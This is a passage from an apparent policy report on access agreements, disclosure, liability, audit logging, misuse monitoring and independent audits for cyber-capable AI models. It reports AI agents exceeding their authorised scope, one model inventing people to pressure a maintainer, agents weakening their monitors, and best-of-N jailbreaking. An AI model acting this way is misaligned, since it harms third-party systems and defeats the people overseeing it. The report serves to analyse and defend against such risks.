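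After access ends, a former user may still have exploits, passwords, attack tools and an agent's notes from using the model. The agreement should list what the user must delete, what the user must keep as a record, and which duties continue, especially the duty to report unfixed flaws. Hanstock raises a related problem with testing firms, which may train an agent on findings from one client and then use it to test a competitor. A ban on reusing findings without the client's consent would address this, though neither the developer nor the client can easily prove that a firm has deleted every copy.

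### Handling the vulnerabilities that a model finds

The standard contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic have given customers ownership of the models' output, but only as between developer and customer. A hospital's tester may own the text of a report and still have no right to publish the flaws in the hospital's systems. OpenAI's addendum mentions responsible disclosure only as an example of acceptable work and sets no deadlines for it. A fuller clause would specify who may hold a finding and to whom the user must report it, forbid its sale, and require secure storage.

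Project Glasswing shows the risk of secrecy in an access agreement. Its partners first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. They had a good reason, since news of their flaws could make them targets, but a flaw in widely used software also endangers companies outside the programme. Representative Josh Gottheimer told Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks, as Quartz (2026) reports. In May Anthropic changed the terms. Partners may now share findings with other security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to responsible disclosure norms, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

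A better rule would have separated the two kinds of flaw from the start. The bank and its tester can keep a mistake in the bank's own network setup confidential, but a flaw in software that thousands of organisations run should go to whoever maintains the software, even if the bank would prefer to keep it secret.

In coordinated disclosure, researchers often give the maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That schedule suits a person who finds a few flaws a year. If a model finds 3,000 in one open-source project and the maintainers can fix 10 a week, they will have fixed about 130 after 90 days. If the finder reports everything on the first day and publishes on schedule, attackers get a list of about 2,870 unfixed flaws. If the finder instead waits until every flaw is fixed, the wait is nearly six years, and other models will probably have found many of the flaws by then.

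The agreement should therefore make users confirm findings before reporting them, and report the serious ones first. In the example, the maintainers could fix all 150 serious flaws in 15 weeks, or in about half that time if a tested patch with each report doubled their speed. Users could send minor flaws in batches at a pace agreed with the maintainers, with the disclosure deadline for each batch counted from the day it arrives. If attackers start to use a flaw, it should be disclosed before its deadline, since secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

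The law can also require a manufacturer to report a flaw earlier than an agreed schedule allows. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If a tester tells a manufacturer about a flaw at 9 a.m. on Monday and includes reliable evidence that criminals are using it, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, even if everyone has agreed to 90 days of silence.

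An authorised test doesn't trigger this duty by itself, because the Act counts exploitation only when a malicious actor does it without the owner's permission. It's less clear whether an agent that strays into a third party's system counts as a malicious actor. From December 2027, manufacturers must also report a flaw they find in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. A confidentiality clause should state explicitly that all such reporting duties override it, so that a company's lawyers don't spend the first 24 hours deciding whether it may report.

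### Who pays when an agent exceeds its scope

Some testing contracts now include a warranty that the client's permission covers whatever the agent does autonomously. Hanstock reports that no court has tested these warranties. A valid warranty may help if the agent tries an unexpected technique on the hospital's own server, but it can't replace the supplier's consent.

OpenAI's addendum puts most of the cost on the customer. If a third party wins money from OpenAI because someone used the customer's credentials in breach of the addendum, the customer must reimburse OpenAI, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. Suppose the hospital group's own team uses Daybreak, its agent breaks into the supplier's login service, and a court orders OpenAI to pay the supplier £500,000. On the addendum's wording, the hospitals would owe OpenAI that sum plus legal costs, even if they had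 written a clear scope and the model went outside it. They also seem to be liable if a thief steals their key and uses it in breach of the addendum.

This gives customers a strong reason to supervise their agents and guard their accounts. But it gives the developer less reason to fix a model that exceeds its limits, a fault customers cannot fix themselves. It would be fairer for customers to pay for harm from causes they control, such as a wrong address or a missing network block, and for developers to pay when a model exceeds a clear and properly enforced scope. Often both will have contributed, as in the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. A court would need detailed records to divide the blame, and a contract could set the shares in advance for common cases.

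Hanstock suggests the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a model. While an approved self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the car is immune from offences about the manner of driving, and liability falls on the company that put the vehicle on the road. The comparison works for a model's own misbehaviour but less well for scope, because each user writes a new scope and may write it badly, whereas the rules of the road are the same for every driver.

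UK law on liability may change, though probably not soon. In its October budget, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Its stated concern is insecure products, and it hasn't said whether it favours a right to sue, legal duties on vendors or both.

### Users whom a contract can't reach

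Contracts deter people who can be found and have something to lose. If a user is anonymous, the developer has nobody to sue and can at most close the account. The identity check at the start therefore does more than any later clause to make the agreement enforceable. The check fails if the user stole an identity, because the developer then has the name of the person it was stolen from, not the user's.

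A user whose identity is known may still be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A shell company with $10,000 in the bank can lose at most $10,000 in court, even if its contract promises unlimited compensation and its owner has sold exploits for $2 million. For the offensive tiers, a developer could ask for insurance, a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company. Insurance would help the victims of an accident, but policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured. Small firms would find these requirements hardest to meet, so the amounts should depend on the systems a firm intends to test.

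If the user is abroad, a court judgment may be hard to enforce. An arbitration clause can help, because most countries have agreed under the New York Convention to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But arbitration binds only the parties to the contract, so the harmed supplier can't use it. It is also far too slow to stop an attack, and it achieves little against a user protected by a hostile government.

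Criminal law can punish people who have no money, but it also takes time. The 2024 attack on Transport for London cost an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the investigation took nearly two years, with help from the FBI, Europol and the Australian police. In July a court sentenced two men, aged 19 and 20, to five and a half years each under section 3ZA. Theirs was only the second case to end in a conviction under that section. One of them had broken bail twice during the investigation. The UK government plans court orders that would restrict suspected hackers before a prosecution is ready, but police don't expect them until late 2027 or early 2028.

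## Keeping records and monitoring use

A court or developer handling a dispute over an agent's break-in needs to know what the agent did. The operator's memory is little help, because an agent can run thousands of commands overnight. A programme therefore needs an audit trail that lets an outsider reconstruct the run, and live monitoring that catches misuse in time to stop it. Both collect information that the client would prefer not to have kept.

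### What an audit trail should contain

Suppose the login supplier in the hospital example notices unfamiliar activity and asks the testing firm to explain it. An investigator with no connection to the firm would need these records:

| Record | What to keep | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who started the run, and every helper agent that it started | The firm's login system and the harness |
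| Authorisation | The signed scope as it stood that day, with any later changes | The client's copy |
| Model version | The exact model, access tier and safeguards behind each answer | The developer's reply to each request |
| Instructions | Everything the agent received, including standing instructions and notes from earlier runs | The harness |
| Tool calls | Each command in full, with its time and result | The program that runs the tools |
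| Targets touched | The address and time of every connection, including those that the proxy refused | The proxy |
| Approvals | Who released which command, and what they saw before they did | The approval tool |
| Findings | Each flaw, the evidence for it, and when the firm reported it and to whom | The firm's report and the recipient's receipt |
| Clean-up | Every account, file or connection that the agent created, with proof of its removal | The target's own logs |

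The log should record the model version for every request because the version can change during a run. OpenAI sometimes reroutes risky-looking requests to a fallback model, so a log that names only the model the user chose would be wrong about which model produced some of the answers.

Helper agents make the first two rows harder to fill in. Hanstock notes that each helper has its own identity, which may last only seconds. Its records therefore need the person's name, the authorisation and an identifier that links the helper to the agent that started it.

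Records of refused connections are also worth keeping. If the proxy blocked the agent from reaching the supplier, that log entry is the firm's best evidence that the unfamiliar activity came from someone else.

### Why the agent's own summary is not enough

A human tester remembers what they created during a job. When an agent finishes, Hanstock writes, someone else has to reconstruct the work from logs that the agent itself produced. Those logs can be wrong without any dishonesty. Suppose the agent creates two test accounts at the hospital, then condenses its notes to save space and leaves out one of the accounts. Its final summary lists only the other account, which the firm deletes. The omitted account stays open until somebody checks the hospital's account system.

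The summary can also be false. Instructions hidden in a target's web page might lead the agent to leave something out. In July, Mythos 5 invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer, so a model could presumably also report falsely that nothing went wrong.

The firm should still keep what the agent wrote, because it can explain why the agent acted. OpenAI learned from its agents' notes that some had recognised the boundary before crossing it to get into Hugging Face. But logs from the proxy and the target are better evidence of what the agent did.

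In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. The records therefore have to be kept on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. The run should also stop whenever the recorder stops, because an agent that crashes the recorder, even by accident, could otherwise continue unrecorded.

### How a tamper-evident log works

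People may also want to alter the records. A firm whose agent broke into a supplier's system could avoid a lawsuit by deleting a few lines from the log. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same fingerprint. The log chains these fingerprints together:

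h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_i is the fingerprint after the i-th record. It works like this:

1. The firm and the hospital agree on a starting value, h_0, such as the reference number of the test.
2. The recorder joins the first record to h_0 and hashes the result to get h_1.
3. It joins the second record to h_1 and hashes that to get h_2, and so on for every record.
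4. At regular intervals it sends the latest fingerprint to the hospital, which keeps it.
5. An investigator later repeats the calculation from the firm's records and compares the result with the hospital's copy.

In a toy version, each record has a number, and the fingerprints start from a value of 1. Each new fingerprint is the final three digits of the result of multiplying the previous one by 31 and then adding the record's number.

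| Record | Number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scans the appointment server | 204 | 235 |
| Agent logs in to the supplier's service | 517 | 802 |
| Agent stops | 86 | 948 |

If the firm replaces the second record with another copy of the first, the last two fingerprints become 489 and 245. The hospital holds 948, so the investigator knows that somebody has changed the log. (The toy is easy to cheat, since the firm could choose a third record that brings the total back to 948. A real hash function makes that infeasible.)

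Someone other than the firm has to hold the latest fingerprint, because the firm can recalculate the fingerprints after altering a record. If the firm kept the only copy, it could replace the old fingerprints with 489 and 245, and the altered log would be consistent. The hospital can also use its copy to detect whether the firm has removed records from the end of the log.

The firm can still rewrite any records newer than the last fingerprint it sent, so longer intervals between fingerprints let it alter more of them. The agents at Hugging Face averaged roughly 150 to 180 recorded actions an hour, so a ten-minute interval would leave the records of about 25 to 30 actions open to change.

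The firm can delete the supplier's account list on the agreed date and leave the chain intact if it stores the list separately and puts only the list's fingerprint in the log. If the agent copied the list itself into the log, removing it would break every later fingerprint. For short secrets such as passwords, the firm should add a long random number before hashing and delete that number too, or someone could find the password by hashing guesses.

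The chain can't reveal events that nobody recorded or entries that were false when they were written. If the agent finds a route around the proxy, for example, the log will pass every test and still be incomplete. The best remedy is a second set of records kept by someone else. If the proxy recorded 1,204 connections to the hospital's servers and the servers recorded 1,219, the firm has to explain the 15 connections missing from the proxy's log.

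Developers need similar records of what their own staff do. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises to record each time a reviewer opens a customer's conversation in a "tamper-proof" log that reviewers can't suppress or modify. That protects customers against a dishonest reviewer, but someone outside Anthropic would have to hold the log's latest value to detect a change made by the company itself.

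### Monitoring while the agent works

The audit trail is mostly useful after a run. During the run, classifiers screen requests and outputs, and the developer can block a request, slow it down or send it to another model. Approved users may still encounter these measures, as well as the model's own refusals. A tester should record which one occurred, since an error from a filter and a refusal from the model have different causes.

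A classifier that judges one request at a time misses attacks that consist of many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that examines all 300 together can detect the attack much more easily.

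Agents can also spread an attack across sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. One agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each session on its own may have looked like ordinary administration.

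A person then reviews what the automated systems flag. Anthropic requires this review by default in its Cyber Verification Program. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support it, so for now the only Bedrock customers who can join are those already exempt from data retention. Anthropic presumably granted the exemptions to organisations it trusts, but it is also least able to examine their work.

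If the reviewer confirms a problem, the developer can ask to see the user's authorisation, pause the run, move the user to a lower tier or close the account. How strongly the developer should respond to an unreviewed flag depends on how often flags are correct.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 10 sessions in a million are harmful, and that a very good classifier catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. For every million sessions, it would flag about 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the flags sent to reviewers would be false.

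In general, if b is the share of sessions that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then

share of flags that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

In the example, this comes to about 1%. Closing an account after every flag would therefore close accounts over about a hundred legitimate sessions for each harmful one. Reviewing all 1,010 flags is feasible, but at 15 minutes each it would take about 250 hours.

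Catching more of the harmful sessions would hardly change the share of flags that are real, because a perfect catch rate would add only a tenth of a session on average. Reducing false flags helps much more. If the false-flag rate were 0.01%, reviewers would get about 110 flags, and 9% would be real. A second, slower classifier could instead screen the original flags. If it kept 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones, about 59 would reach a person and 15% would be real, but the system would miss about one more harmful session. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same company trained both on similar data.

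Reviewing accounts instead of single sessions may help more. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and all ten harmful sessions come from one account. If false flags are spread at random, only four or five honest accounts will get two or more. The attacker's account will almost certainly get at least two, so a reviewer who starts with accounts flagged more than once has five or six accounts to check instead of a thousand sessions.

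False flags cluster on certain users, though. A researcher who writes exploits every day will set off the classifier every day and end up at the top of the reviewer's list, which is part of the burden that monitoring places on legitimate work. This test will also miss an attacker who uses ten accounts once each, unless the developer can link the accounts.

The problem is worse among approved testers, whose permitted work looks like an attack. If an offensive tier has 100,000 sessions, again with 10 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 5% of the harmless sessions, there will be about 5,000 false flags, and only about one flag in 500 will be real. For these users, the developer would do better to look for departures from the authorisation than for hacking. A command aimed at a host outside the registered scope, or a burst of work outside the agreed hours, would be more informative than the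 presence of exploit code.

### The conflict with confidentiality

Monitoring across sessions works only if somebody keeps material from earlier sessions, including any source code, passwords and unfixed flaws. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. At that pace, a single store with 30 days of their work would hold roughly 5,000 flaws, many still unfixed, and few other targets would be as useful to a hostile state.

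Under zero data retention, an AI developer doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs. Customers had often relied on this when their contracts or legal duties barred them from leaving such data with a supplier. On 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models. It now keeps those models' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

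OpenAI responded in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. In September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks.

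| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and outputs | What the developer's staff can see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Nothing by default; a few approved reviewers can open conversations, for example after a flag | In force since 9 June for Mythos-class models, including Fable |
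| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | No prompts or outputs, if the customer turns on fully automated review | Public beta for eligible organisations |
| OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer, on storage it controls | The category and severity of an alert | Available to approved customers who set up the storage |
| OpenAI: private retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, in encrypted form | The category and severity of an alert, and content only if the law requires review | Available; OpenAI can impose it on customers who would otherwise have zero data retention |

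By default, OpenAI keeps customers' logs for up to 30 days. In Daybreak, it generally requires Private Safety Processing for GPT‑6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention.

Anthropic's new system reached public beta in late November, according to Pogorelec, though not yet on Microsoft's cloud. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review, so an outsider who hears that a firm uses the system still needs to find out which parts it has turned on. Anthropic exempts some customers from retention in the meantime. The real-time classifiers still apply to them, but with nothing stored there is much less to analyse across sessions.

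Storing logs in each customer's account removes the single large target, because a thief would have to break into each account separately. It doesn't always make an individual customer safer. A bank can probably guard its logs as well as Anthropic can, but a testing firm with five employees may not be able to. Encryption gives only limited protection, because the monitoring software has to read the content, and an attacker who took over that software could probably read it too.

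### Who investigates an alert

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a suspicious pattern triggers a flag that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The flag contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team can load it into their existing alert system. Anthropic sends these flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves that provider's systems.

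Alerting the customer works well when a bank's key has been stolen or its agent has accessed the wrong database by mistake. The bank wants the problem solved, and its staff can read the full conversation and call the employee involved. Alerts work much less well with a malicious customer, such as a shell company that passed verification in order to attack others, because the attackers receive the alert and learn that they have been noticed.

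OpenAI keeps more power to act, because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to enforce its rules. But it doesn't see the content, so it can't check whether an alert is right. If most alerts are false, as in the example above, enforcement will mainly affect honest customers. They can appeal by sharing their records, but a dishonest customer can refuse to share theirs or send an edited version.

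A hash chain would help detect edits to the records. The customer would hold the records and the developer would hold only the latest fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long with a common hash function and in practice reveals nothing about the work. If the customer later shared its records, the developer could use the fingerprint to check that they were unaltered.

OpenAI may go further and withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to an honest company but gives a dishonest one time to stop any misuse. Withdrawing zero data retention also cannot recover content that OpenAI never stored.

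CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that in August Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI by letting its customers hold both the case and the alert. That seems too far for the offensive tiers, where the developer should at least receive the alert because it may be the only party with both a reason to act and the power to cut off access.

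Gogia also warned that Private Safety Processing doesn't give a company a forensic record, and that zero data retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer. The testing firm therefore has to keep its own audit trail whatever the developer stores. It usually has to keep it for longer than 30 days, because investigations can be slow; police needed nearly two years to investigate the attack on Transport for London. The firm could delete passwords and account lists on the agreed dates, delete the details of each flaw once the owner has fixed it, and keep the times, addresses, approvals and fingerprints for several years.

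## Auditing the company that grants access

The developer of a restricted model writes the access rules, decides who meets them, monitors the users it approves and sells them the service. Other industries usually divide these jobs among separate bodies. The developer may also compete with the firms it turns away. For example, Anthropic sells a code scanner, Claude Security, and a start-up that wants to build a rival scanner on the same model needs Anthropic's approval.

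These roles can bias decisions towards leniency as well as strictness. Suppose a bank pays the developer $5 million a year, and one of the bank's testers sets off a serious alert. The developer has a reason to delay suspending the bank, because it could lose the contract. Refusing a two-person start-up would lose it almost no revenue, even if the start-up would have used the access well. This can happen without dishonesty, because a hurried reviewer with an ambiguous file may choose whichever decision will cause less trouble.

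Some of the checking can be internal. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board, and examines whether the company's risk management and controls work. Internal auditors know the systems and can work all year, but the developer pays their salaries, and a rejected applicant would have little reason to trust their conclusions.

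### What an auditor would test

An outside auditor of an access programme could run six tests, each with a measure that allows comparison between companies and over time:

| Subject | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions and refusals | Give a random sample of files to reviewers who don't know the original decisions | Share of decisions the reviewers would change, counted separately for admissions and refusals |
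| Speed of suspension | Trace confirmed cases of misuse back to the first flag | Median and longest time from flag to suspension |
| False blocks | Compare samples of blocked and allowed requests with the users' authorisations | Share of legitimate requests that the filters block |
| Logs | Carry out 200 known actions from test accounts, then ask for the records | Share of the actions that the records show correctly |
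| Comparable applicants | Match applicants with similar evidence, such as competitors and non-competitors | Gap in approval rates and waiting times |
| Staff access to customers' findings | Match each time an employee opened a customer's data with a recorded reason | Share of openings without a valid reason |

The auditor should sample admissions and refusals separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the check rejected 585 people, so a random sample of 300 files would include only about 18 refusals. Drawing 150 files from each group gives a much more precise estimate of how many refusals were wrong. Even if the reviewers agreed with all 150 refusals, they might still disagree with up to about 2% of those they hadn't read.

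Rereading files is a poor way to find malicious users who got in. Ten of the 9,415 people admitted in that example were malicious, and a sample of 150 admissions would have only about a 15% chance of including even one of them. A malicious user's file would probably also look fine, since it had already satisfied the developer. The auditor could instead submit fake applications, with invented companies and forged client references. The board would know about the test, but the admissions staff wouldn't. If two of 20 fakes got through, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 10%, although the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%. The auditor would learn more from how the two fakes got through than from the percentage.

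An average suspension time can hide the slow cases that matter most. Suppose a developer confirms 20 cases of misuse and suspends 18 of the users within two hours but the other two only after six days. The median is under two hours, but at GPT‑6.2 Astra's typical pace on Zero Energy, each of the two slow cases left time for about nine break-ins. The time should also be measured from when a case is flagged, not from when a reviewer opens it, so that the figures include time spent in the queue.

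A developer could get a perfect score for speed by suspending everyone its filters flag, most of whom would be innocent. The auditor should publish how quickly the developer suspends users, along with the share of suspensions it later reversed.

False blocks need the same care, because a developer and its critics can quote very different figures for the same filter. Suppose that 99,900 of 100,000 requests are legitimate, and the filter blocks 2% of those along with 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The developer could say that the filter blocks 2% of legitimate requests, a critic could say that 96% of the blocked requests are legitimate, and both would be correct. The auditor should publish both figures. If the developer doesn't store some customers' prompts, the auditor would have to ask those customers for the data.

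Comparing similar applicants is the most direct test for favouritism, but the samples will often be small. If a developer approved 31 of 40 ordinary security firms and 22 of 40 similar firms that compete with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 6% of the time. That result would justify reading all 80 files, though it wouldn't prove bias. The auditor should also check whether the developer's own products meet the rules it sets for others. Claude Security, for example, complies with Anthropic's rule against letting customers prompt the model.

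The auditor could test the records of staff access by asking an employee to open a dummy customer's file without a reason and seeing whether anyone notices. The auditor could also serve as the outside party that regularly collects the latest fingerprint of Anthropic's log of staff access to customer files.

The developer's records don't fully show what customers do with their access. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever builds the harness around a model should have to assess what the whole system can do, because that party controls it. In an access programme, the customer often builds the harness. An auditor could trace 20 approvals to the customers and compare their work with their applications for access. The auditor would need the customers' consent, or a clause in the access agreement that requires them to cooperate.

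An annual audit may also come too late. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and the access programmes have changed quickly too. An audit of Anthropic's programme from January to September 2026 would not cover its current three tiers. It would be better to collect the simple measures every month and repeat the fake applications whenever the entry rules change.

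### What outsiders have examined so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent audit of a cyber access programme. Outsiders have examined the models, some of the companies' wider AI risks, and their general security controls.

Government institutes test the models. The UK's AI Security Institute mainly measures what a model can do. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. That result helps a developer decide how tightly to restrict the model, but it doesn't show whether the developer gives the right people access.

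The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Anthropic's safeguards in June during the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Riegler and colleagues, the government lifted the suspension on 30 June, after CAISI's researchers judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI tested how well the safeguards held up, but not how Anthropic chooses the users for whom it loosens them. The government also attached conditions about detecting security risks, collaborating on standards and reporting malicious activity. The reporting condition relates closely to the daily running of an access programme, and an auditor could check whether Anthropic meets it.

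METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has had much deeper access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. So an outsider with inside access was able to contradict the company publicly. METR's work concerns the risks of Anthropic's AI development, not how the company vets its cyber users. Its access is still the best precedent for an audit of admissions, because an auditor would need to see the same files, flags and decisions as the staff.

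In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests the controls that a company uses to protect its customers' data. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC‑1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments. A SOC 2 examination could cover much of two of the six tests, those on logs and staff access. But it mostly checks whether a company follows the controls it has described, so a developer with a bad admissions rule could pass by applying the rule consistently.

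### What the White House commitments cover

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity risks.
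- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these teams and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed some with the Trump administration. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their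 work.

The order of the dates could also create a conflict of interest. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and it might reasonably ask the auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be judging its own work, which Desai warns about.

The commitments don't expressly cover access programmes. Neither Mascellino's summary nor the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* mentions vetting users. The statement describes controls to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but not a criminal who passes an identity check and orders a model to attack a hospital, because the model would be doing what its user asked.

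The commitments can be read more broadly. The controls must also address cybersecurity risks during deployment, which include misuse by an approved customer, so a company could count its access programme among its controls and ask the auditor to examine it. But the wording doesn't clearly require this, and a company could probably meet every commitment without its auditor reading any customer applications. The companies could settle the question by listing user vetting as a control in the minimum standards due in January.

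### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work in an industry that would benefit from strict rules, but they are probably right, since a developer comparing two quotes has little reason to pay more for the auditor more likely to find problems.

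Cyber access programmes create a further conflict of interest, because many penetration testing experts work for firms that use them or want to join them. A firm with Red Team Access could lose, or fear losing, one of its main tools after writing a harsh report about Anthropic. Accountants don't have this problem, but they may not be able to tell whether a blocked exploit request was legitimate. Desai says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A mixed team would help, as long as its technical members don't depend on the developer for access in their other work.

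A government institute would avoid the commercial conflict, but a US agency would have a different conflict if it audited Specialized Access. The US government reviews new applicants for that tier together with Anthropic, so the agency would be judging decisions its own government helped make.

The simplest improvement would be for the board committee to appoint the auditor for a fixed term of, say, four years. The developer would pay each year's fee into a separate account before the work began, and would have to publish its reasons if it dismissed the auditor early. An even stronger arrangement would be for several developers to pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. The signatories have already agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, so they could negotiate this there. But they would have to agree on who controls the fund, and they might choose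 someone undemanding.

### What the auditor may publish

Under the accord, the external auditor reports to the board committee. Mascellino's summary lists no duty to publish anything. A private report may get problems fixed, but it can't reassure a rejected applicant or a hospital worried about who has access to these models.

METR's November assessment shows that publication can be hard even when both sides want it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

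An audit of an access programme should need fewer redactions, because most of the six measures are counts, times and percentages. A rival or an attacker would gain little from learning that reviewers would have changed 4% of refusals. The auditor should withhold applicants' names, unfixed flaws and the details of any fake application that succeeded, at least until the developer has closed the gap that let it through. The auditor also has to be careful with figures for small groups. If only one water company applied, the refusal rate for water companies would reveal whether it was refused.

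The auditor should hear the developer's objections, then make the final decision about what to withhold. It should also state what it examined, what it left out and roughly how much it removed. Otherwise a customer could mistake a clean report on log-keeping for an endorsement of the whole programme.

Government reviews can be secretive too. Trump signed an order in June that set up a voluntary federal review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. In September a group of advocates asked him to publish the review's framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the models.

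### Whether the auditor can force a change

An auditor can usually only report what it finds. Under the accord, the board committee is responsible for making sure the company fixes problems. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The June order doesn't supply them either, because it explicitly rules out reading the review as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). The EU's AI Office has had stronger powers since August and can now restrict a model's availability, but whether governments should control access themselves is a broader question than how to audit a company.

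The auditor probably should not be able to give the developer orders. If it told the developer to admit a particular firm or loosen a particular filter, it would have to assess the results of its own decision the following year. It does need the power to demand records and interview staff, because otherwise the developer could choose what the auditor sees and hide the worst cases.

The developer can still commit in advance to act on the findings. It could promise that the board committee will answer each serious finding in writing within 30 days, and that the auditor may publish the finding with or without an answer. It could also agree to stop admitting people to a tier if more than a set share of fake applications get through. Large customers can add pressure by asking for a recent audit before they renew a contract. If there is an urgent danger, such as a stolen account that the developer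 refuses to suspend, the auditor should have permission to warn the victims and the authorities without waiting for the board.

### Keeping the auditor from collecting secrets

An auditor that worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI could hold the identity documents of thousands of security professionals, details of weaknesses in both companies' filters, and a large collection of unfixed flaws. A hostile state might find it easier to break into the auditor than into either developer.

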